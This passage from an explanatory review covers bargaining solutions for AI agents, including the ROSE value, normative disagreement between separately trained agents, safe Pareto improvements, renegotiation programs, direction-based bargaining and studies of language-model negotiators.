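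The weapon doesn't let Vendor 2 extract any more than before. If Vendor 2 spoils $200 worth of food, Vendor 1's alternative to a deal is worth $200 less, but so is the deal. The table compares the two values for different abilities that Vendor 2 might acquire at no cost.

| Vendor 2's new ability | Coco value (Vendor 1, Vendor 2) | ROSE value (Vendor 1, Vendor 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
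| Burn $200 of its own profit | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Destroy $200 of Vendor 1's profit | $340, $340 | $560, $120 |
| Destroy $200 of Vendor 1's profit, but only if both are at the beach | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |
| Add $200 to Vendor 1's profit | $540, $340 | $760, $120 |

### Unpaid help and conditional threats

In the last row of the table, Vendor 2 gets nothing for lending its van, which is a drawback of threat resistance. A reader raised the same problem using the example of a baker who has already baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him one cent. In the model, throwing the bread away is the same as giving it to her and then destroying its value. So a solution that ignores an agent's power to destroy value at no loss to itself must also ignore its power to withhold value at no loss to itself.

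The reader suggested that the baker could call Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she has to offer $1.01. If she is only 50% likely to want bread and pays only when she does, she has to offer $2.02. Either way, the baker covers his costs on average but makes almost no profit. He would do better with another customer, since Alice would have to beat that customer's offer.

The result also depends on who can commit to a price. If the baker and Alice must agree on a price before anything changes hands, each can make a demand when they have the initiative, and the ROSE value splits the gain equally. In Diffractor's example, an object worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer sells for $9.

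Threats can still work if they are conditional. In the fourth row of the table, Vendor 2 can harm Vendor 1 only at the beach. When Vendor 2 has the initiative, Vendor 1 now prefers the airport even without being paid, so Vendor 2 keeps its full $200 instead of $140. On average it gains $30. A more destructive trap would not increase this gain, because under the ROSE value an agent never gets more than the highest payoff it could get without payments. Diffractor therefore calls the solution threat-resistant rather than threat-proof.

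It isn't clear that a solution should ignore all conditional threats. One reader gave the example of a homeowner who can defend some gold against a thief. Defending the gold works like a conditional threat because it makes stealing worse for the thief without changing the thief's other options. Few people would want the homeowner's share not to reflect this ability. Diffractor later reported another candidate that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

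### More agents and no payments

For larger groups, Diffractor first tried applying the Shapley value to what each coalition would get against everyone else, treating both sides as single agents. This can give an agent less than it could guarantee itself. In Diffractor's example, one agent is a bomb in a shared house, with a utility of 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The other agents would each lose much more than 1 in an explosion, so any coalition of the bomb and other agents prefers to prevent the explosion and accept the bomb's utility of −1. Almost every coalition is therefore worse off when the bomb joins, and the bomb's Shapley value is close to −1, although it could get 0 by exploding.

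The final version instead puts the agents in a random order of initiative. The last agent would do what is best for itself. The agent before it can pay it to do something more useful, and each earlier agent takes the later payments into account. In each order, an agent receives the amount it adds to what the agents before it could extract, and its ROSE value is the average over all orders. Diffractor proves that no agent receives less than it can guarantee itself, and that unconditional powers of destruction still have no effect.

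If agents can't pay each other, Diffractor uses fictitious transfers, as in the derivation of the Nash solution. A point on the Pareto frontier is a *ROSE point* if calculating the ROSE value with that point's weights gives the same point. In a two-agent bargaining problem, this means each agent gives up the same weighted amount of utility compared with its own best outcome that the other would accept over disagreement. Diffractor has not proved that every game without payments has a ROSE point.

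In the cluster example, Agent 1's share at the ROSE point is 0.556. Suppose Agent 2 threatens to wipe Agent 1's disks if talks fail, which moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). Agent 1's share under the Nash solution falls from 0.667 to 0.333, but the ROSE point doesn't move, because the most Agent 2 could demand was already the whole cluster. Real fallback options still affect the ROSE point, because they limit what the other agent can demand. If both agents have fallback hardware and the disagreement point is (0.1, 0.6), Agent 1's share is 0.383 at the ROSE point and 0.387 under the Nash solution.

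A ROSE point is also at least as good for both agents as a coin toss that lets the winner choose any outcome the loser would accept over disagreement. With the disagreement point at (−1, 0), the Nash solution gives Agent 1 less than the average of 0.5 it would get from the toss.

The same bargaining problem can have several ROSE points. Suppose again that two agents get nothing without a deal and can choose plans worth (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), or lotteries over them. The ROSE points are (0.75, 0.75), (0.5, 0.833) and (0.833, 0.5), and each agent prefers a different one. Diffractor tentatively suggests bargaining again over which point to choose, with each agent's utility at its worst ROSE point as its new fallback. Here, the new disagreement point is (0.5, 0.5), and the remaining ROSE points give each agent between 0.667 and 0.778. Another round narrows the range to between 0.722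 and 0.759, so the choice of point soon makes little difference to either agent.

Diffractor has not proved that this always works. One reader objected that an obstinate agent could still threaten to ruin everything to win the last small share. Diffractor replied that agents cannot prevent others from being obstinate but can respond in a way that makes obstinacy unprofitable, much as Yudkowsky's rule does for unfair offers.

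## What if agents disagree about which agreement is fair?

Two agents can each follow a reasonable bargaining solution and still fail to agree. In the cluster example, suppose Agent 1 follows the Nash solution and Agent 2 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky. Agent 1 asks for 66.7% of the cluster and Agent 2 for 38.2%. Their demands add up to about 105% of the cluster, so if neither gives way, both get nothing. This can happen even if neither agent lies or makes threats and both know each other's utilities perfectly.

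*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for AI systems whose owners train them separately and then let them interact.

### When reasonable rules conflict

In a pure coordination problem, several equilibria are efficient and the players don't care which one they reach, whereas in a bargaining problem they prefer different ones. A bargaining problem is easier if it is symmetric, meaning that whenever the payoffs (a, b) are possible, so are (b, a). Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with three games in which two players each choose B or S.

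| Game | Both choose B | Both choose S | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the symmetric game, the players can toss a coin between B and S and get 2.5 each on average, and no impartial rule gives them a reason to reject this. In the asymmetric game, impartial rules conflict, because B has the larger total payoff (5 compared with 4) but S is better for the worse-off player. The Nash solution is a coin toss between them, worth (3, 1.5), because the product of the two players' payoffs is then 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

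Each of these rules maximizes a *welfare function*, which scores an outcome by how good it is for the players as a group. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where owners separately train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

Impartiality rules out some demands. Suppose the efficient equilibria give the two players payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1). Both players prefer (15, 10) to (11, 1), so a player who insists on (1, 11) can't defend it with any impartial welfare function.

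Part of the disagreement in the asymmetric game comes from rules that need a common utility scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't need one, and both select the same coin toss. Agents that used only scale-invariant rules would therefore agree in this game but would still disagree about the cluster.

### Agents that train separately

Stastny and colleagues tested small reinforcement-learning agents in four games. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. The third was a repeated version of the asymmetric game above.

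The fourth was a new coin game in which two coins appear at once. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one player benefits from it more than the other. Only the player with the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The players' combined payoff is largest if they always collect the cooperation coin. A rule that also takes equality into account lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a disagreement coin.

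Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to maximize a welfare function given by its designer and to punish partners who deviate. The welfare function was either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality. Other agents used LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function. A LOLA agent takes into account how its own behaviour changes what its partner learns.

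In the social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together when the separately trained agents had matching welfare functions, and much worse when they didn't. The researchers scored each pair from 0 for complete failure to 1 for an outcome that maximizes at least one agent's welfare function. In the new coin game, two tit-for-tat agents that both maximized the total payoff scored 0.82. When the second agent penalized inequality instead, the score fell to 0.12.

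With the two agents' welfare functions swapped, the score stayed above 0.8, probably because each agent's rule then favoured the other player, so neither demanded more than its partner would allow. Different ideas of fairness are mainly a problem when each agent's idea favours that agent, and owners have an incentive to choose rules that favour their own agents.

In the repeated asymmetric game, tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions kept choosing different options because their design included no way to respond to the disagreement. In the new coin game, they sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. LOLA agents clashed in the repeated asymmetric game even though nobody had given them a welfare function, because separate training runs had converged on different efficient outcomes. An agent can therefore insist on a particular division that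 its owner never chose.

### Accepting more than one norm

One remedy is to give an agent several acceptable welfare functions. The agent picks again at random from its set if its partner seems to be following a different function, and it punishes only real defection. In the repeated asymmetric game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the new coin game, the mismatched pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both functions.

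However, flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both functions follows whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so each owner wants its own agent to be stubborn and the other's to be flexible.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose that in the asymmetric game, player 1 insists on (4, 1) and player 2 on (2, 2), and that both outcomes are equilibria. Player 1 can't average more than 2 from the clash, because otherwise it would do better by insisting on (4, 1) than by accepting (2, 2), and (2, 2) would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't average more than 1. Giving a stubborn partner more than this would reward its stubbornness, so agents that can't be exploited get at most (2, 1) when they clash, and may get much less.

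The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, an assumption that Stastny and colleagues admit may be unrealistic. Agents with private utilities would also have to work out whether a partner follows a different rule or has different preferences.

### Making disagreement less harmful

A *safe Pareto improvement* makes a dispute about fairness less harmful without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for principals who let representatives bargain for them.

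In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If only one country has an army, it invades and gets 5, while the other gets −5. Having an army is therefore better whatever the other country does. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which it trusts to bargain well but whose actions it can't predict, so war is possible.

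The parliaments can jointly give their commissions new instructions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Actual payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
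| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same decision as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that where there would have been a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was or which side would have backed down. If each commission would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

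The commissions have to keep treating a clash as a disaster. If they used the actual payoffs, demanding would always be best, so both would demand and each country would get 1. Aliceland would lose from this if Bobbesia's commission would otherwise have backed down, because Aliceland would then have got 2.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. It also assumes that they make corresponding choices in games with the same structure. Finally, each parliament's instructions must take effect only if the other parliament gives matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

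Private utilities complicate this scheme. If Bobbesia doesn't know how bad a clash would be for Aliceland, Aliceland can instruct its commission to value a clash at −1 instead of its true value of −3. The commission will then be more willing to demand the desert, and Bobbesia can't tell that the instructions are dishonest.

Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and each chooses between two projects. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can forbid stealing and have Robot 1 value each pair of projects as it did when it stole and Robot 2 guarded. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard, and the robots choose between projects as before.

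*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to someone who decides which game others will play. Whether Alice and Bob would be better off playing chicken or receiving $5 each depends on how they would play chicken. But if two games have the same structure and every outcome of one is better than the matching outcome of the other, choosing the better game is safe however they play.

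### Promises that others can check

It may be hard to verify that a commission treats a harmless clash as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore uses promises that others can check afterwards. In a *token game*, for example, the players each write an option, such as "dare" or "swerve", on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. The words have no effect of their own, but the players have promised in advance what they will do after each combination.

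Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add promises to pay or to burn utility. In their example, based on the game of chicken, Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for Player 2 than conceding, so Player 2 would never concede without payments. Payments make conceding useful because it produces the largest total payoff.

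| Tokens (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs in chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players have promised to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

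Every payoff in the token game is 2.5 plus half the original payoff. This only changes the scale, so the players should choose their tokens as they would have chosen their actions in chicken. Neither player ends up worse off than in chicken, whatever actions they would have chosen there.

The players keep some risk of a crash to preserve the structure of the game. If they instead promised that two "dare" tokens would lead to (4, 4), daring would be best for each player whatever the other did. A player whose opponent would otherwise have swerved would then get 4 instead of 5.

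Burning utility can help for the same reason. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, the players can't improve Player 1's payoff from an outcome worth (4, 0) without also raising Player 2's, which would change how Player 2 plays. They can instead switch to a plan worth (5, 5) and have Player 2 burn its 5, which leaves (5, 0). Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if two players can't find a safe improvement of this kind without burning, then burning can help only one of them.

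The players can also sell the utility they would otherwise waste. In chicken without the option to concede, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise, and payments between them can't produce a safe improvement. But they can promise that if both tokens are "dare", they will swerve and pay a total of 24 to an outside bettor, which leaves each of them with −9 as before. They sell the right to this payment in advance. A bettor who expects each player to dare with a probability of 1/6 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for it. At that price, each player gains about 0.33 whatever happens. Only the bettor needs to estimate how the players will behave.

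Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared these methods on random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Both burning and payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable than in earlier methods, and payments helped more. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to choose between safe improvements, because players who can pay each other can divide the gains in more ways. The methods with payments assume that players can transfer utility without loss and never run out of money.

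### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments don't try to predict what their commissions will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines whether players who make predictions and maximize expected utility would also want safe improvements. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before acting.

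Agents can clash even if they can read each other's code. Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, or (3, 1). Slot 2 is worth (1, 3), Slot 3 is worth (1, 1), and failing to meet is worth (0, 0). Each owner may expect the other to submit a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives in to any program that always insists on a different one. The best response is a program that always insists on your own favourite. If both owners reason this way, their assistants insist on different slots and there is no meeting.

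A *renegotiation program* adds some steps to an owner's original program, its default:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, it looks up a replacement that is at least as good for both players.
4. If both programs name the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

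The owners could agree to use Slot 3 whenever their demands clash, so that each gets 1 instead of 0. Neither has to lower its demand, and a program that would have won its favourite slot still wins it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an owner never loses by adding renegotiation, provided it is sure that other programs won't treat it worse for doing so.

### A guaranteed minimum

The owners may still disagree about the replacement. Owner 1 would rather replace a clash with Slot 1, and Owner 2 would rather replace it with Slot 2, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program specify a set of acceptable replacements instead of one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap.

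Suppose two agents can reach (4, 1), (1, 4) or any lottery between them, and a clash gives them (0, 0). The worst efficient outcome for each agent is worth 1. If Agent 1 demands (4, 1) and Agent 2 demands (1, 4), the programs proceed as follows:

1. They find that their defaults would clash at (0, 0).
2. Agent 1's program accepts any replacement that gives Agent 2 exactly 1 and Agent 1 at least 1.
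3. Agent 2's program accepts any replacement that gives Agent 1 exactly 1 and Agent 2 at least 1.
4. The only outcome in both sets is (1, 1), so each agent gets 1 instead of 0.

Agent 1 can safely make this offer because it gives Agent 2 no more than conceding would have. Agent 1 can still get 4 from a partner that accepts (4, 1). If Agent 1 also offered replacements worth 2 to Agent 2, Agent 2 would have a reason to reject (4, 1) and hold out for 2. The guarantee is therefore only 1, although a coin toss between the two demands would give each agent 2.5.

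Each program must be able to adjust its set to the other program's. Suppose Agent 2's program would have settled for (3, 0.8). If Agent 1's program always accepted (1, 1) as well, the fixed rule might pick (1, 1), and Agent 1 would lose 2. To avoid this, Agent 1's program adds only outcomes that are at least as good for both agents as the one they would otherwise reach.

In Stastny and colleagues' asymmetric game, the efficient outcomes are (4, 1), (2, 2) and lotteries between them. The guaranteed minimum is (2, 1), which is also the most that two agents can get from a clash in this game if neither is exploitable.

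The value of the guarantee depends on the worst efficient outcome. In the original cluster example it is worth nothing, because giving one agent the whole cluster is efficient and leaves the other with 0, the same as no deal. If a clash would instead damage both agents' servers and leave each with −1, the guarantee would be worth 1 to each. In that case it protects agents from destructive conflict, but not from a very one-sided deal. In the desert example, it doesn't even prevent war. Invading an unarmed country is efficient because no other outcome gives the invader 5, so the guaranteed minimum is −5.

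### Would agents accept the guarantee?

The proof relies on strong assumptions about the players' beliefs. Each player must be certain that other programs won't treat it worse for renegotiating or bargain harder because it accepts more replacements. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild. DiGiovanni is more cautious in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. The agenda lists these beliefs among the assumptions to relax or understand better. DiGiovanni also writes there that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so "invites exploitation".

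The example with (4, 1) and (1, 4) shows why. Without the guarantee, Agent 2 gets 1 if it concedes. If it demands (1, 4), it gets 4 if Agent 1 concedes and 0 if they clash, so demanding is better only if the probability of a clash is below 75%. With the guarantee, Agent 2 gets 1 from a clash, the same as from conceding, so it has nothing to lose by demanding (1, 4). If both agents reason this way, they always clash and get (1, 1). If Agent 2 would otherwise have conceded, the guarantee lowers Agent 1's payoff from 4 to 1.

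An agent can respond by offering the fallback only to partners that don't raise their demands because of it. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its partner takes part in the safe improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that its partner would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% from every partner because it expects most of them to take part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that this partner would not. The agent meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

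As with other ways of making conflict less harmful, the agent has to prove what it would otherwise have demanded. In the model, agents can do this because they read each other's source code, but real agents may not be able to verify each other's programs so precisely. The model also assumes that players submit their programs without first seeing each other's choices, whereas real agents may try to commit early and announce it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but says the work needs more checking.

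A *surrogate goal* might avoid the need for such proof. An agent gives its successor a harmless goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Suppose Agent 1 threatens to jam Agent 2's servers. If Agent 2's successor cares slightly more about a set of decoy servers, Agent 1 does better by threatening the decoys. The successor concedes as much as Agent 2 would have, but if talks fail, Agent 1 jams only the decoys. Agent 1 would then need to verify only the successor's goal. The timing could matter, because an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal can demand more, knowing that its original goal won't be at stake.

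The guarantee also assumes that the players know each other's utilities. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that safe improvements are possible with private utilities too, using an earlier framework for programs with private information. But agents would then have a reason to misreport their minimum. Suppose the agents reach (1, 1) by a lottery that selects each agent's favourite plan with a probability of 20% and conflict otherwise. If Agent 2 claims that Agent 1's favourite plan is worth 2 to it instead of 1, the lottery has to give Agent 2 a claimed utility of 2, so the probabilities change to 1/7 for Agent 1's favourite plan and 3/7 for Agent 2's. Agent 1 still gets 1, but Agent 2's true utility is 1.86. Agent 2 would then rather clash than concede, since conceding gives it only 1.

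DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default but worries that people or early systems could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out safe improvements, and whether giving them material on the subject helps. DiGiovanni says its researchers have so far found that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even with a lot of context.

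## How do AI agents bargain in practice when utilities are private?

Agents who have to report their utility functions can often gain by lying, as Armstrong argued. A mediator can avoid part of the problem by asking agents only which of two plans they prefer. An agent may easily answer that even if it can't, or won't, put a number on either plan.

### Bargaining by directions

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, propose a method of this kind, which they call DiBS, short for direction-based bargaining solution. It applies to plans that can vary continuously, such as shares of a cluster or a budget, and works as follows:

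1. The mediator finds each agent's favourite plan.
2. Starting from some plan, it asks each agent which small change the agent would like best. The answer is only a direction and doesn't say how much the agent would gain.
3. It multiplies each direction by the distance between the current plan and that agent's favourite, and adds up the results.
4. It moves the plan a small step in the combined direction and returns to step 2, until the pulls cancel out.

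In symbols:

new plan = current plan + step size × Σ (distance from agent's favourite × agent's preferred direction)

The mediator can work out each agent's direction without asking the agent to name it. It can suggest plans close to the current one and ask whether the agent prefers them, and the agent answers only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". With enough answers, the mediator can find the direction as precisely as it likes. It can find the agents' favourite plans in the same way.

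Weighting by distance stops the result from depending on where the mediator starts. In the cluster example, Agent 1 always wants to raise its share x, and Agent 2 always wants to lower it. If the mediator gave them equal weight, their pulls would cancel and the plan would stay wherever it began, even at a 90:10 split. With distance weights, the agent further from its favourite plan pulls harder. Agent 1 pulls x up with strength 1 − x and Agent 2 pulls it down with strength x, so they balance at x = 0.5.

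The same is true of any two agents who each want as much of the cluster as possible. Agent 2's false claim that its utility is 1 − x, which helped it under the Nash solution, therefore makes no difference here, because its true and claimed utility functions have the same favourite plan and the same preferred direction. Rescaling a utility function can make it steeper or flatter, but the favourite and the preferred direction stay the same as long as better plans still rank above worse ones.

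In an example from Gupta and colleagues, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. Agent 1's gain over disagreement is 1 − x², and Agent 2's is 1 − (1 − x)². Agent 1 would still rank every x in the same order if its gain were 1 − x⁴ instead.

| Rule | Chosen x if Agent 1's gain is 1 − x² | Chosen x if Agent 1's gain is 1 − x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.596 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.618 |
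| DiBS | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A mediator who learns only directions gets the same answers in both cases, even though the two cases have different Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that no such mediator can find either solution in every problem.

DiBS achieves this robustness by ignoring agents' preferences over lotteries. An agent whose gain is 1 − x⁴ is more risk-averse than one whose gain is 1 − x², and the Nash solution responds to that difference. Ignoring it is an advantage if the curvature is exaggerated or is an artifact of fitting a utility function to data. If the curvature is real, DiBS loses information about what the agent wants.

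Agents can still lie about their favourites. Suppose two agents set the temperature of a shared server room, and one wants 24 degrees and the other 18. When the plan is a single number, DiBS always picks the average of the favourites, here 21. If the first agent answers every question as though it wanted 30, the average becomes 24, which is what it actually wants.

The method replaces a common scale for utilities with a common scale for plans, and the choice of that scale can be arbitrary too. Suppose two agents are choosing a time limit for jobs, and one wants 1 hour and the other wants 4. The average is 2.5 hours. If the mediator averages jobs per hour instead, the preferred values are 1 and 0.25, and their average of 0.625 corresponds to 1.6 hours per job.

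The formula contains no disagreement point either. If the agents in the cluster example had fallback hardware worth 0.1 to Agent 1 and 0.8 to Agent 2, any x between 0.1 and 0.36 would benefit both. DiBS would still return x = 0.5, which Agent 2 would refuse because it would get only 0.707.

No small change benefits every agent at a plan where the pulls cancel out, and the plan is efficient if the utility functions are strictly concave. Gupta and colleagues also state that the process converges to such plans from any starting point if the utility functions are smooth and curve downwards at some minimum rate, and the steps shrink at a suitable pace. They don't say how fast it converges. The pulls may also cancel at several plans, so the starting point could affect which one the agents get.

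The published proof of convergence is incomplete. It requires each agent's pull to satisfy an inequality for changes in every direction, but it covers only changes along the agent's preferred direction and at right angles to it. If an agent's utility curves 20 times as sharply on one issue as on another, the inequality fails for some changes in between. The process may still converge in such cases, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

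Gupta and colleagues tested DiBS in two simulations. In the first, ten agents in two groups chose positions on a plane. Each agent wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other. DiBS, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky all produced balanced formations. The researchers then squared one group's costs, keeping their signs, which left the agents' rankings of outcomes unchanged. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations shifted heavily in that group's favour, while the DiBS formation stayed balanced. This result illustrates the theorem on rescaling more than it tests whether DiBS is fairer, because the researchers chose the one kind of distortion that DiBS is designed to withstand.

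The second simulation tested whether comparisons can replace directions. A mediator divided a fund among 5 to 50 stocks for ten simulated investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk. The researchers ran 100 scenarios for each number of stocks and measured how far the result was from the one exact directions would give. The error fell with more comparisons and rose with more stocks. Even when the mediator asked fewer questions per step than there were stocks, the median result was closer to the target than the starting portfolio was. But the most accurate version asked each investor 10,000 questions per step for up to 1,000 steps, which a program could answer but a human owner could not.

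### Rules for negotiating programs

Researchers have written negotiation rules for software since the 1980s. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, assumed that separate companies would each program an agent for their own benefit, so they designed the rules of the encounter instead of the agents. They wanted rules that are simple, waste nothing, treat agents alike, need no central authority, and give no company a reason to switch to a manipulative strategy.

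In one model, an agent has a goal, such as reaching a certain place, and the goal has a *worth*, the most the agent would give up to achieve it. Either the goal or its worth can be private. For example, two cars at an intersection can tell each other's goals from their lanes, but neither knows how much the other values getting through.

Before bargaining, the agents declare what their goals are worth, and an agent can gain by understating this. Suppose two robots can carry out a joint plan that takes 8 units of work in total and is worth 10 units to each. If they split the gain of 12 equally, each does 4 units of work. If the first robot claims that the plan is worth only 6 to it, the apparent gain is 8 and each should get 4 of it, so the first robot does 2 units of work and the second does 6. But if both claim a worth of 3, the plan seems to take more work than it is worth, and they give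 it up.

An agent can also gain by hiding a goal that another agent will achieve as a side effect. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, a husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife wants to take the car to a baseball game. Her trip will empty the garage, so if he keeps quiet about the carpentry, she can't ask for anything in return.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared a strict mechanism for private worth with a tolerant one. The strict mechanism was more stable but less efficient. Myerson's trading example showed the same conflict, in that case between honesty and profitable trades.

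Another approach searches for efficient deals through proposals alone. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) considers agents choosing a standard computer, where the best operating system may depend on the processor. The protocol arranges the issues as a tree, with the processors as the first branches. In each round, each agent secretly proposes the branch that could still lead to its best remaining outcome. Once both agents have proposed the same branch, even in different rounds, the protocol opens the choices for the next issue. An agent can return to an earlier branch if the new choices are worse than it expected.

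The agents reach an initial agreement when both have proposed the same complete configuration. They then look for changes that would benefit both until they reach an efficient deal. They only need to rank outcomes and never report their preferences, though each learns something about the other's preferences from seeing which branches open. The protocol aims for efficiency and doesn't select a fair point on the Pareto frontier. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) instead uses a mediator that repeatedly asks the agents for bids until it finds an efficient outcome.

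### Reading preferences from offers

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, programs bargain over several issues before a deadline without knowing each other's utilities. Many entrants estimate the other agent's preferences from its offers, assuming that it starts with offers that give it high utility and concedes first on the issues that affect its utility least. An option it offers often is therefore probably one that gives it high utility, and an issue on which it rarely changes its offer probably affects its utility a lot.

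Suppose another agent makes ten offers for a computing contract. All ten include a Monday start, seven include the same amount of memory, and five include premium support. A program negotiating with that agent would infer that the start date matters most to it. If two packages are worth 70 points to the program and only one starts on Monday, the program should offer that one, because it loses nothing by doing so and probably helps the other side.

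The program also needs to decide how much to concede. A rule that Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings described in 1998 sets a target that falls over time:

target = best − (best − minimum) × t^(1/β)

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Suppose an agent's best deal is worth 100 and its minimum is 40. With β = 0.2, it holds out almost to the end and its target is still 98 halfway through, while with β = 2 it concedes early and its target is 58 by the same point. Because the program decides how much to concede separately from which offer to make, it can search for joint gains without giving up more than it planned.

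This inference can fail if the other agent knows it is being made. An agent can keep repeating a demand it doesn't care about, then give it up in return for something valuable. An agent that repeats its opening offer until the deadline reveals very little.

Estimates of this kind can also help language models that negotiate in ordinary sentences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) tested such estimates in six-party negotiations, with 500 trials for each method. All six parties agreed in 37% of trials without the estimates, 46% when one agent used them, and 62% when every agent did. The rate was only 32% when every agent relied on a language model's own guesses about preferences. Under every method, somebody proposed an acceptable deal in at least 93% of trials, so in most failed negotiations the parties had found an acceptable deal but did not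 settle on it.

### Several issues and no side payments

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much value language-model agents leave unclaimed. Agents from two unnamed model families negotiated 160 job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five settings each, giving 3,125 possible packages. Each agent saw only its own point table, whose weights added up to 100. On one issue, both agents wanted the same setting. On two others, their weights differed, so both could gain if each gave way on the issue it cared less about.

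The agents agreed in 96.2% of negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals was efficient. The average deal fell 20.5% short of the largest possible total. In 76.6% of deals, the agents missed the best setting on the issue where they wanted the same thing.

Li and colleagues compared these deals with packages drawn at random from those that both sides would accept. A random package would have lost 24.1% of the total, so the agents did slightly better. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, they did no better than chance. Li and colleagues told half of the agents to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed the other half to misrepresent them. The first group lost 19.5% and the second lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, so lying doesn't explain most of the loss.

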